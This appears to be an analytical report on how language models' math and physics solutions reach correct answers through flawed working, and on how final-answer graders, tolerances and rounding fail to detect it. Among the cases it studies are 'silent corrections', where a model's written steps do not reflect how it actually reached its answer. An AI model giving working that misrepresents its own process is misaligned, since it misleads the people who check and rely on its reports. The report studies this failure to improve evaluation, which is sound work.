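# Compensating errors and lucky rounding in AI models' calculations: how wrong working gives the right number, and how to detect it

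## What a grader sees when the number is right and the working is wrong

A large language model given a mathematics or physics question normally writes out a series of steps and then states an answer. The answer can be correct even when the steps contain a mistake. A second mistake may cancel the first, or the question may ask for a rounded value, and the rounding removes the difference the mistake made. Both also happen in school homework, but programs mark most language model solutions, thousands at a time. These programs usually compare only the final answer with a stored one and do not check the steps.

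In *final-answer grading*, the grader marks a solution only by comparing its last stated answer with a reference answer. The grader ignores the *derivation*, the written steps between the question and the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as the normal method in mathematics benchmarks. It is fast and inexpensive and needs no human judge, but it cannot handle a proof, which has no single answer to compare.

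### From the answer to the mark

*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes in detail a current grading program for MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The program takes the last expression the model put in a box or, if there is none, looks for an explicit phrase such as "the final answer is". It then puts the model's answer and the reference into a standard form, so that units, currency signs and different ways of writing a fraction don't matter. If both can then be read as ordinary numbers, the program accepts a gap of up to 10⁻⁶. As a last resort, it treats them as algebraic expressions and accepts the answer if their difference simplifies to zero.

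A grader's *tolerance* is how far a number can be from the reference answer and still be accepted. Tolerances vary a great deal. *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a paper on grading scientific calculations, includes a prompt for an answer checker under which two answers match if they agree after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 passes for 32/11. Under that rule, accepted answers can differ by nearly 0.01, about ten thousand times the gap the MATH check allows.

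A grader can also make mistakes when it looks for the final answer. If a solution has no boxed answer, a program could take the last number in the text. Dhanakshirur and colleagues rule this out because a digit in the middle of the working may happen to equal the reference, and the solution would then earn a mark for an answer it never gave. The grader in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models that run on local machines, does fall back on searching the text for numerical values and other patterns. It gives each response one of four labels: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (no usable answer in the text) or hard failure (a crash, a timeout or no output). A right number at the end of wrong working is labelled "correct", since none of the other three labels fits.

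Using a language model as the grader does not by itself change this. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade answers to 400 short-answer Olympiad problems. Their prompt included the instruction "You must NOT grade the reasoning or steps, only the final result." On 800 solutions, this grader agreed with human experts 98.9% of the time. This shows that it matches final answers very well, but gives no evidence about whether the derivations were correct.

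Designers have good reason to make answer checks lenient, because strict ones reject correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined the 100 problems in the benchmark PHYBench that have public solutions. Under a strict reading of the benchmark's score, 56 problems still had no accepted answer after up to five attempts. The audit attributed 40 of these failures to the grader, 13 to faults in the benchmark and only 3 to the model. A looser comparison prevents wrongful rejections by the grader, but it may also accept a number that is slightly wrong because the working is wrong.

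### Slips and false positives

A *slip* is a local mistake in arithmetic, algebra, sign, copying or counting inside an otherwise suitable method. Writing 7 × 8 = 54 or copying 13 from the question as 31 is a slip. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which planted errors in models' working to see how the models recovered, treated copying errors and calculation errors separately. The correct version of a miscopied number still appears earlier in the text, where the model can find it again, but the correct result of a miscalculation does not.

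A *false positive* is a solution with a correct final answer and an error in its derivation. The error can be a gap in the argument rather than a slip, as in an example from Luong and colleagues. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried straight lines, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 considered no other kind of function. A typical short-answer benchmark would pass this solution, while an Olympiad jury would give it few points or none.

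### One equation, five kinds of error

A model can make slips and still reach the right answer in several ways. The table lists workings for the equation 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13, whose solution is x = 5. All of them end with 5, but every row after the first contains at least one false line.

| Case | The question asks for | Working as written |
|---|---|---|
| No error | x | 3x − 6 + 4 = 13; 3x − 2 = 13; 3x = 15; x = 5 |
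| Compensating errors | x | 3x − 2 + 4 = 13; 3x + 2 = 13; 3x = 15; x = 5 |
| Masked error | x to the nearest whole number | 3x − 6 + 4 = 13; 3x − 2 = 13; 3x = 16; x = 5.33; answer 5 |
| Immaterial error | the absolute value of x | 3x − 6 + 4 = 13; 3x − 2 = 13; 3x = 15; x = −5; answer 5 |
| Openly repaired error | x | 3x − 6 + 4 = 13; 3x − 2 = 13; 3x = 11; no, the 2 has to be added, so 3x = 15; x = 5 |
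| Silent correction | x | 3x − 6 + 4 = 13; 3x − 2 = 13; 3x = 11; x = 5 |

*Compensating errors* are two or more slips that would each change the answer alone but cancel out together. In the table, the 3 outside the bracket multiplies the x but not the 2, which turns −6 into −2. Then the +2 moves to the other side of the equation without changing sign. Either slip alone leads to 3x = 11 and x = 11/3, but both together give x = 5.

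A *masked error* reaches the last computed value, but rounding, taking the integer part, a threshold or the grader's tolerance then removes it. Here 13 + 2 has become 16, so the computed x is 5.33 instead of 5. The grader would have caught the error if the question had asked for one decimal place. Wang and colleagues report a real case in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still answered 3, which is correct.

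An *immaterial error* is an error in a claim that the requested answer does not depend on. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for |x|, the size of x without its sign, and the working has x = −5 instead of x = 5. This is close to a masked error, since taking the absolute value also discards information. But rounding hides an arithmetic slip only if the slip is small enough, whereas no mistake about the sign of x can change |x|. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of models' solutions to hard physics questions, has a clearer case. One model misdescribed how a wave passes through a slab in a way that affects the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude.

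In an *openly repaired error*, the model writes a false line, admits it and replaces it. In a *silent correction*, the model returns to the right value after an error without acknowledging the error. For example, the line after 3x = 11 should be x = 11/3, but the model writes the correct answer, 5. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls these "restoration errors", following earlier work by Dziri and colleagues, and concludes that the written working cannot be the process that produced the answer. The last row of the table could also be a second error, a botched division that happened to give 5, and the row alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

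Researchers sort errors somewhat differently and disagree about which ones to count. Mang and colleagues group early rounding, sign errors in irrelevant parts and double errors that cancel under "Outcome Irrelevance", and tell their checking model not to count errors that a solution openly corrects. Wang and colleagues count a calculation error even if other errors offset it, but let their annotators disregard minor errors that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues are the strictest. Their annotators marked the first false statement in each solution, even if the model later repaired it or it didn't matter. All five faulty rows of the table contain an error under Yeadon's rule, but the openly repaired row has none under Mang's, and the row with the immaterial error may have none under Wang's. The measured rate of false positives therefore depends partly on which rule the annotators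 followed.

### Methods that only happen to work

Someone who reduces 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath gets 1/4, which is correct. Ekhad (2017), in *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, opens with a foreword by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger that retells the story from a probability course for engineers. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, call the trick a "mathematically inaccurate method" and give the condition for it to succeed. With a, b and c standing for digits, striking out b from a two-digit numerator "ab" and a two-digit denominator "bc" works in base ten exactly when

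(10a + b)c = a(10b + c).

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct because 16 × 4 and 1 × 64 both equal 64. There are 720 fractions in which two-digit numbers share a digit in this position and the three non-zero digits are not all the same, but the method gives the right value only for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Striking out the 5s in 15/54 also gives 1/4, but the true value is 5/18.

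Compensating errors and the digit trick are easy to confuse, because both give the right answer only when the numbers happen to suit them. Correcting the two false lines in the compensating row of the table leaves a sound solution by the same method. The digit trick can't be corrected this way, because striking out digits is invalid however carefully it is done. This report covers slips and approximations, not methods like this.

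Mang and colleagues print two model solutions to one question that show the contrast well. In the question, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, and then reflected in the y-axis, and this process is done six times in all. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer is also (−7, −1), because doing the process twice returns any point to its original position.

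One model was asked to undo six rounds of three moves each, but it counted each undone move as a whole round. It therefore undid only two rounds, and reached the right point because two and six are both even. If the question had asked for four rounds, the same method would give (−7, 3), which is wrong.

The other model, which was trained differently, worked out that two rounds cancel and derived the answer from that. It then added a check, in which it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This slip is immaterial because the answer did not depend on the check. The next point in the check, (−7, −1), is correct but does not follow from (7, 1), so this is also an example of silent correction. Final-answer grading gives both solutions the same mark.

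### What the wrong working costs

The answer, x = 5, is still correct even though the working is wrong, and for some purposes the correct value is enough.

If the 4 in the equation is changed to a 5, giving 3(x − 2) + 5 = 13, the same two slips produce x = 16/3 instead of the correct 14/3. For an equation of the form a(x − b) + c = d, the slips cancel only if b(a + 1) = 2c. The original values of 3, 2 and 4 happen to satisfy this condition, but most choices do not. A student who learned from the original solution would pick up two false rules, each of which fails when used without the other.

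The other cases cause problems later and are harder to notice. The masked slip does no harm until someone needs a decimal place in the answer. The immaterial slip does no harm until someone uses x = −5 from the working in another formula to answer a follow-up question. After a silent correction, the answer is sound, but readers can't learn how to get it because the working omits the step that led to it.

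People also read a score on a hundred problems as a sign of how a model will do on the next hundred, and a mark is poor evidence of that when two errors cancelled to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry about training data, since developers often keep a model's solutions as training examples whenever the final answer matches the reference answer. An error that the model openly corrects is the mildest of the five in all these respects, because someone could safely follow the solution on the next equation once the withdrawn line is removed.

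## How two slips cancel: signs, factors and counts

The two slips in 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 cancelled because the numbers happened to have the right values. Slips can cancel for other reasons, some of which depend much less on the numbers.

Suppose the answer is a function f of the quantities x₁, …, xₙ in the working, and the slips change these quantities by d₁, …, dₙ. The slips cancel if

f(x₁ + d₁, …, xₙ + dₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ).

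A small slip moves the answer by about its own size times the rate at which the answer responds to that quantity, written ∂f/∂x. So for small slips, the separate effects must add up to zero:

(∂f/∂x₁)d₁ + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)dₙ = 0.

If the answer is 3x₁ + x₂, for example, a slip of +2 in x₁ needs a slip of −6 in x₂ to offset it.

This "first-order" condition is exact for sums but only approximate for products. In 20 × 30, raising the first number by 5% and lowering the second by 5% have separate effects that add up to zero, but the product is 21 × 28.5 = 598.5 instead of 600. Conversely, doubling one factor and halving the other gives exactly the right product, although the separate effects, +100% and −50%, don't add up to zero.

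The slips in 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 also break the first-order rule. Either slip alone lowers 3x from 15 to 11, so their separate effects add up to −8. But the first slip changes the constant from −2 to +2, so moving it across the equals sign without changing its sign raises 3x by 4 instead of lowering it by 4, which brings 3x back to 15. When slips are large, the effect of one can depend on the other, so the only safe test is to work out the answer with both in place.

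### Signs within one product

The sign of a product depends only on whether the number of minus signs in it is even or odd. Two wrong signs in the same product therefore always cancel, whatever the numbers are. So do four, but three leave the product with the wrong sign.

Suppose a product involves n sign choices, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Score each choice +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score of one choice is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Because the choices are independent, the average of all n scores multiplied together is (1 − 2p)ⁿ. That average is also the chance that the final sign is right minus the chance that it is wrong. The two chances add up to 1, so

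P(final sign right) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

With p = 0.02 and n = 10, this gives 83.2%. The chance of making no sign error is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. The other 1.5 percentage points come from working in which an even number of sign errors cancel out. The table shows how this part grows with the length of the product, with p still at 0.02.

| Sign choices in the product | Final sign right | No sign error | Right through cancelled errors |
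|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.08% | 96.04% | 0.04 points |
| 10 | 83.2% | 81.7% | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 72.1% | 66.8% | 5.3 points |
| 40 | 59.8% | 44.6% | 15.2 points |

With 40 sign choices, a quarter of the correct final signs come from errors that cancel. In very long products, the final sign is right about half the time, almost always because errors cancel.

### Signs on separate terms

Sign errors on separate terms of a sum rarely cancel. Writing the wrong sign on a term t changes the total by −2t, and a second wrong sign, on a term u, changes it by −2u. The total is still correct only if t + u = 0, that is, if the two terms are equal and opposite. With more than two wrong signs, the affected terms must add up to zero.

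Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, give a real example. The model Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix, a single number calculated from a square grid of sixteen. It used cofactor expansion, which multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid and combines the four results with alternating signs. The correct total was

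345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83.

The model got the alternating sign of the third term wrong and wrote

345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323.

Further sign errors on the other three terms could not have corrected this. The terms with the wrong sign would have had to add up to 120, and no selection from 345, −160 and 18 does.

A second slip in the third term could have cancelled the first. The model had written that term as −(−4) × 30, where the first minus sign was the error. If it had then simplified −(−4) to −4, a common mistake, the term would have been −120 and the answer 83. A grader that checks only the final answer would have accepted this solution, with its two sign errors, after rejecting the one with a single error.

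### Amounts that are added

Two slips in a sum cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose each slip is equally likely to be any whole number from −9 to 9 except zero. Whatever the first slip is, only one of the 18 possible values for the second cancels it, so two slips cancel 1 time in 18. Three slips add up to zero 1 time in 27. If a later step multiplies the second of two slips by 3, the first must be three times as large as the second and opposite in sign, and the chance of cancelling falls to 1 in 54.

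Slips of this kind are much less likely to cancel than sign errors. In ten additions, each with a 2% chance of such a slip, cancelled slips account for only about 0.09 percentage points of the correct totals, compared with 1.5 points for ten signs in a product with the same error rate.

Real arithmetic slips are not spread evenly over the digits, which can make two slips more likely to cancel. If every slip is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two of them cancel half the time. In general, the chance of cancelling is the sum of P(d) × P(−d) over all possible slips d, so it is highest when slips take only a few sizes and are positive as often as negative.

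A forgotten carry and a forgotten borrow can cancel. Someone working out 47 + 38 − 19 might add 7 and 8, write down 5 and forget to carry the 1, which gives 75 instead of 85. Subtracting 19 from 75 requires borrowing from the tens column. If they then forget to reduce the tens digit by 1, they get 66, which is the right answer. The first slip alone gives 56 and the second alone gives 76. Each slip changes the result by 10 because it mishandles a single ten, and the errors have opposite signs because one slip occurs in an addition and the other in a subtraction. Two forgotten carries would have made the error larger.

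### Counting some things twice and leaving others out

In counting problems, a solver can count some items twice and miss the same number of others. Consider the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. There are 30 multiples of 2, 20 of 3 and 12 of 5, which makes 62. This total includes some numbers more than once, so the usual method subtracts the multiples of 6, 10 and 15, and then adds back the multiples of 30, because it has now subtracted them once too often:

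62 − 10 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 44.

Now suppose a solver makes two slips. They subtract the multiples of 30 where they should subtract the multiples of 15, and they forget the final step of adding back the multiples of 30. They get

62 − 10 − 6 − 2 = 44.

The first slip alone would give 46, and the second alone would give 42. The faulty count includes 15 and 45 twice and leaves out 30 and 60, so the two extra entries cancel the two missing ones.

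For the numbers up to 50, the same slips give 51 − 8 − 5 − 1 = 37 instead of the correct 36. The faulty method still counts 15 and 45 twice but now leaves out only 30.

For any upper limit N, the faulty count is too high by the number of multiples of 15 minus twice the number of multiples of 30. Every second multiple of 15 is a multiple of 30, so this excess is 0 when N leaves a remainder below 15 on division by 30, and 1 otherwise. The faulty method is therefore right for half of all upper limits. A checker who tried it with a limit of 100 would get 74, which is correct, and might conclude that the method was sound. A limit of 80 would expose the error, since the faulty method gives 59 and the correct count is 58.

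### One mistake made twice

The probabilities so far are for slips that are independent of each other. But someone who believes a false formula will use it every time it seems to apply, and so make the same error each time. Whether these errors cancel depends only on how the calculation combines them.

Suppose a solver thinks the area of a circle is π times the square of the diameter, when it should be π times the square of the radius. Every area comes out four times too large. If the question asks for the ratio of two circles' areas, the two factors of 4 cancel and the answer is right for any pair of circles. If it asks for the sum of the areas, the answer is four times too large. Similarly, if a solver wrongly adds the same amount to two quantities, the error cancels in their difference but doubles in their sum.

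Yeadon and colleagues describe a frontier model's solution to a hard physics question. The calculation had two parts, called sectors, and each contributed a Jacobi symbol, a function from number theory written (a/n), where n is an odd positive number. The symbol equals 1 or −1 when a and n have no common factor. The model wrongly included an extra factor of (2/n) in each sector. The final answer multiplied the two sectors together, so the extra factors became (2/n)², which equals 1, and the answer was correct.

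For some values of n, this slip does no harm even in a single sector. For example, the symbol (2/7) is 1. But (2/3) and (2/5) are both −1, so for those values the answer for one sector alone would have the wrong sign. In the question about both sectors, the slip cancels for every n, so changing n would never reveal it. This is the main practical difference from independent slips, which normally stop cancelling when the numbers change.

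The sign formula does not apply to a repeated mistake either. Suppose that, with probability p, a solver holds one false belief that reverses all n signs in a product. The final sign is then always right if n is even, and wrong with probability p if n is odd. With independent slips, by contrast, the final sign would become less reliable as n grew.

### Berkeley's "twofold mistake"

In his 1734 pamphlet *The Analyst*, the philosopher George Berkeley argued that the calculus of his day gave correct results only because its users made two errors that cancelled. Through this "twofold mistake", he told them, "you arrive, though not at Science, yet at Truth." The pamphlet is reprinted with notes by Douglas Jesseph in Berkeley's *De Motu and The Analyst* (1992).

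His main example is the tangent to a parabola, the straight line that touches the curve at one point. For the curve y² = 4x at the point (4, 4), the task is to find the subtangent, the distance along the x-axis from directly below the point to where the tangent crosses the axis. The correct value is 8. By similar triangles, the subtangent equals the height of the point, 4, times any step along the x-axis, divided by the amount the tangent rises over that step.

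In a step of 5, from x = 4 to x = 9, the curve rises by 2 and the tangent by 2.5, so the correct subtangent is 4 × 5 / 2.5 = 8. The first mistake is to use the curve's rise instead of the tangent's, which gives 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. The second mistake is in calculating the curve's rise, r. The curve's equation gives 8r + r² = 20, but users of the calculus dropped r² as negligibly small, which gives r = 2.5 instead of 2. With both mistakes, the subtangent is 4 × 5 / 2.5 = 8.

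For this curve, the two mistakes cancel whatever the size of the step, and Berkeley stressed that the step could be a foot or a yard long. The first mistake treats the curve's rise as if it were the tangent's, and the second changes the curve's rise into exactly the tangent's.

Jesseph notes, however, that Berkeley never shows that errors compensate in every use of the calculus, and that some of his later examples rely on unjustified assumptions. One works only if a certain ratio equals 1, which is not generally true. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) disputes that the founders of the calculus made a logical error at all, and argues that they had the means to justify dropping such terms.

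Both that paper and *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) also raise a problem of circularity, citing an analysis by Andersen. Berkeley found the right slope without the calculus by using a theorem of Apollonius about tangents to a parabola, which already gives the slope. This is a serious flaw in a derivation of the tangent. Someone judging a solution faces a milder version of the same problem, because showing that two errors cancelled exactly usually requires working out the correct result another way.

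### Which sign errors models make

The 323 example comes from a large collection of sign errors that Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar built. They tested five openly available models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The models calculated 4 × 4 determinants with whole-number entries from −5 to 5, and solved problems using integration by parts, a calculus technique that replaces one integral with another and introduces a new minus sign each time.

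The models produced 18,145 solutions. A program compared each boxed answer with an exact reference value and allowed no tolerance. Language models then looked for the first wrong value in each solution with a wrong answer. They classed it as a sign error only if it had the right size but the wrong sign. People reviewed the ambiguous cases.

The classification comes from *LinAlg-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026), and has three families of sign error.

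| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | The alternating signs of the expansion go wrong partway | + − − in place of + − + |
| Parity | A term is missing the sign that belongs to its position | A plus where the position requires a minus |
| Parity | The position's sign is applied wrongly or twice | A minus where the position requires a plus |
| Product | A multiplication has the wrong sign | (−3) × 5 = 15 |
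| Product | Two minus signs are not resolved | −(−4) becomes −4 |
| Product | A negative entry is treated as positive | −2 enters the working as 2 |
| Standalone | An operation goes the wrong way | Adding in place of subtracting |
| Standalone | A sign changes in a step with no working shown | 6 becomes −6 |

In the earlier benchmark, product errors made up 75.8% of sign errors on 3 × 3 matrices. On 4 × 4 matrices, parity errors were the largest group, at 61.0%. In the integration problems, the most common sign error was a sign that changed without any working.

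These categories determine where a second slip would have to fall to cancel the first. A parity error reverses the sign of a whole term, and a product error in one of that term's factors reverses it back, as in the hypothetical repair of the 323 example. A second parity error on a different term normally doesn't cancel the first.

In the final collection, the models wrote a minus in place of a plus 1,037 times and a plus in place of a minus 491 times. The imbalance was stronger in integration by parts (337 to 111) than in determinants (700 to 380). Wrong minus signs made up 88.4% of these errors for Phi-4 and 85.8% for Mistral-Small, but only 41.8% for Gemma. These are counts, not error rates, which would also depend on how often each sign was correct.

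The researchers looked inside the networks for a cause and found that some models had layers, or stages of the computation, that push towards a minus sign whether or not it is correct. None of the layers they identified as most responsible for writing the sign had a fixed bias towards plus. They suggest that the bias towards minus comes from written mathematics, where negative numbers have a minus sign but positive numbers usually have no sign.

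A habit like this would cause several slips, and their combined effect would depend on the calculation. If the model makes two factors in a product negative when both should be positive, the errors cancel. If it subtracts two positive terms that it should have added, both errors lower the total, and the answer is further off than it would be with only one error.

The 1,037 and 491 errors all come from solutions with wrong answers. A solution in which two sign errors cancelled would have passed the first check and been grouped with the correct solutions, which no judge searched for errors. The study therefore can't show how often cancellation happens.

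*LinAlg-Bench* has the same gap. It tested ten models on 660 problems and classified 1,156 failures, all of them wrong answers. Sign errors rose from 33 on 3 × 3 matrices to 114 on 5 × 5 matrices, but their share of failures fell from 33.0% to 17.2%, mainly because models often gave up or invented an answer on the larger matrices. Agarwal and colleagues recorded only the first error in each failed solution, so the results also don't show how often one sign error follows another.

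### When one slip makes another more likely

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured whether errors are more likely right after other errors. They studied tasks in which a model tracks a changing state over many steps, such as the order of a list after a series of swaps. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step (95% confidence interval 2.8–3.4%) and 8.9% after a step with an error (8.2–9.6%), or 2.87 times as high. The intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

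The sign formula assumes that one sign error does not make another more likely. To see how much this matters, take a product with ten sign choices. If each sign had a 3.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the final sign would be right 76.4% of the time, with 73.0 percentage points coming from working with no sign error and 3.4 from cancelled errors. If the chance instead rose to 8.9% immediately after an error, the error-free share would stay the same, because the higher rate applies only after an error. The cancelled share would rise to 4.3 points, and the final sign would be right 77.3% of the time.

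So clustering produces about a quarter more correct signs that result from cancelling errors. It also slightly improves the score, even though the model makes more mistakes. The effect on sums is smaller in absolute terms. Clustering produces more pairs of slips, but a pair cancels only if the two slips are equal and opposite.

These figures are only a rough guide, for two reasons. Following a list through a series of swaps differs from algebra, so the rates for sign errors in a derivation could be higher or lower. Guo and colleagues also report a single pair of rates for all the solutions they analysed. Difficult problems produce more errors, so they supply more than their share of the steps that come just after an error. Part of the 2.87 ratio may therefore reflect differences between problems rather than one error leading to the next. Either way, a solution with one known slip is more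 likely than average to contain another.

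## How rounding, whole-number answers and tolerances hide an error

An error can stay hidden without a second error to cancel it if the question doesn't require, or the grader doesn't check, the part of the number that is wrong.

### The distance to the boundary

Rounding hides an error when the right value and the wrong value lie between the same two rounding boundaries. *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) defines a rounding boundary as a point where the rounding function is discontinuous, which means that the rounded result jumps from one value to the next. The boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on for rounding to the nearest whole number, and at 1, 2, 3 and so on for taking the integer part of a positive number.

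Suppose the boundaries are u apart and the error moves the last computed value by e. Let D be the distance from the right value to the next boundary in the direction of the error. The error stays hidden if |e| is less than D. If the right value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to u, so

P(error hidden) = 1 − |e|/u, for |e| < u.

An error of u or more always crosses a boundary, so its chance of staying hidden is zero.

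For an answer to two decimal places, u is 0.01. Rounding hides an error of 0.001 in 90% of cases and an error of 0.005 in half of them. If a slip changes the third decimal by 1 to 9 units, each equally likely, rounding hides it half the time on average. It hides the same kind of slip in the fourth decimal 95% of the time on average.

As with cancelling slips, whether rounding hides an error depends on its effect on the final value. If a later step multiplies by 10, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.01, which always changes an answer rounded to two decimals.

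The formula is unreliable when the exact answer is a round number. If the right value is exactly 5 and the question asks for the nearest whole number, the boundaries are at 4.5 and 5.5, and rounding removes any error smaller than 0.5. If the question asks for the integer part, 5 is itself a boundary, so an error of −0.0001 changes the answer to 4, while an error of +0.9 has no effect.

### A wrong product in the third decimal

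Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained language models to calculate probabilities in networks of variables that influence one another. One of the solutions they print comes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before this training. It had to find the probability that a variable equals 0, as a weighted average of 0.83 and 0.22. It wrote

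0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.4067 + 0.1112 = 0.5179.

The second product should be 0.1122, which makes the sum 0.5189. Both sums round to 0.52, the answer the model gave. The rounding boundaries are 0.515 and 0.525, so the sum could have been too low by up to 0.0039, or too high by almost 0.0061, without changing the answer. The actual error was 0.001. It would have shown up if the answer had been required to three decimals, or if someone had checked that the model's two unrounded probabilities add up to 1.

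The researchers' grader rounded the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities to two decimals, then measured the gap between them by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. In training, the model earned the accuracy reward if this distance was below 0.01. The formula for the final tests also accepts a distance of exactly 0.01. Read literally, it would pass 0.51 and 0.49 against a reference of 0.52 and 0.48, although the researchers describe this setting as an exact match.

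They then asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to look for arithmetic errors in 80 solutions for each type of question, and told it not to count rounding at intermediate steps as an error. On two of the three question types, their grader often marked solutions from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models correct despite arithmetic errors. Lu and colleagues think this is likely because the grader rounds to 0.01.

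The printed example supports that explanation, but there is weaker evidence of how common such cases are. One of the researchers checked 30 of o4-mini's verdicts on arithmetic and agreed with 23. If o4-mini reports an error in a sound solution, the case looks just like a masked error, because the solution is flagged but its answer is correct. Some of the flagged errors may also have been real but irrelevant to the answer, or may have cancelled out.

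Rounding hid larger mistakes in this study too. In each question, someone had observed a variable, set one to a chosen value, or done both. In many questions this information didn't change the answer at two decimal places, so a model that ignored it could still be right. The researchers left these questions out of their main analysis. Of the 8,000 test questions of each type, 3,940 remained with an observation, 2,098 with a set value, and only 712 with both.

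For the questions with both, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 73.3% on the full set and 16.4% on the 712. Rounding explains only part of this gap, because the researchers chose the variables at random. In some of the questions they left out, the changed variable had no influence on the one the question asked about.

### The integer part of a wrong sum

The cube-root solution from Wang and colleagues shows how large a masked error can be. The problem writes ∛2 as a continued fraction,

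∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + 1/(d + …))),

where the letters are positive whole numbers, and asks for b. The model correctly found that a is 1 and that b is the integer part of 1/(∛2 − 1). It also correctly rewrote this expression as ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It then gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.84732, an error of −0.53, or almost 14%.

An error of this size stays hidden about 47% of the time if the right value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two whole numbers. Here the right value was 0.847 above the boundary at 3, so a downward error of 0.53 did not cross it. An upward error of the same size would have given 4.38 and the wrong answer. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have exposed the actual error, because 3.847 rounds to 4 and 3.318 rounds to 3.

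The next letter, c, would also have exposed the error. To find c, a solver subtracts 3 from the sum, takes the reciprocal and keeps the integer part. The correct sum gives 1/0.84732, or about 1.18, so c is 1, while the model's sum gives 1/0.31758, or about 3.15, which would make c 3. The model began this calculation "to confirm" its answer and wrote the correct expression for the reciprocal, but never worked out its value. It wrote that the process would repeat similarly and gave 3 as its answer.

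### Counting values below a threshold

A threshold is a single boundary, so the formula with u does not apply, and only each value's distance from the threshold matters. Yeadon and colleagues describe a solution to a question that asked how many eigenvalues of a theory with extra dimensions of space lie below 14. These eigenvalues determine the masses of the theory's particles. The correct count is three, with eigenvalues at 0, about 11.79 and about 11.85.

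The model inferred from a symmetry argument that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice. This is false, since 11.79 and 11.85 are separate eigenvalues. The model also used a wrong frequency in its estimate. But it still placed exactly one pair below 14, which together with zero gave the correct count of three.

The two real eigenvalues are both more than 2 below the threshold, so an error of 2 in either would not have changed the count. With a threshold of 11.82, the correct count would have been two (zero and 11.79). The model's argument could not have produced that answer, because if every eigenvalue except zero comes in an exact pair, the count below any positive threshold is odd.

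This case is more serious than a wrong digit in a product because the false claim about pairs was the main support for the answer. Yeadon and colleagues found only two such solutions among 237 and offer them as illustrations, not as evidence of how often such failures happen.

### Rounding the terms before adding them

Rounding can also introduce errors, and these may cancel as slips do. For example, 2.46 + 3.33 + 1.28 = 7.07, which is 7.1 to one decimal. Rounding each term first gives 2.5 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 7.1, which is also right, because the rounding errors of +0.04, −0.03 and +0.02 partly cancel and leave an error of only 0.03. If the middle term is 3.37 instead of 3.33, the correct total is 7.11, or 7.1 to one decimal, but the rounded terms add up to 7.2 because all three rounding errors now have the same sign.

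The total of the rounded terms is right if the combined rounding error is less than half a unit in the last place. With two terms, the errors have opposite signs half the time, which always gives the right total. When they have the same sign, the total is right half the time, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The table gives the chance for longer sums, assuming that the rounding errors are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value up to half a unit either way.

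| Terms rounded before adding | Total still right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 41% |

The combined error grows slowly because errors with opposite signs offset each other. For n terms, its standard deviation is √(n/12) units. With 100 terms that is about 2.9 units, while the worst case is 50. A long sum of rounded terms is therefore usually close to the right total but rarely exact in the last digit.

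Many checkers do not treat early rounding as an error unless it makes the final answer wrong. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a paper on medical calculations, includes a prompt that tells the judge to mark a rounding error only when the lost precision pushes the final answer outside the tolerance. A solution whose rounding errors happened to cancel would pass. This leniency is reasonable for rounding, which loses a limited and known amount of precision. It would not cover the 0.1112 above, because the exact product has only four decimals and needed no rounding.

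### What a relative tolerance lets through

Many graders for science and engineering questions accept any answer within a certain percentage of the reference. The accepted range is centred on the reference, so chance plays no part in where its boundaries fall. With a 1% tolerance, every error below 1% passes and larger ones fail.

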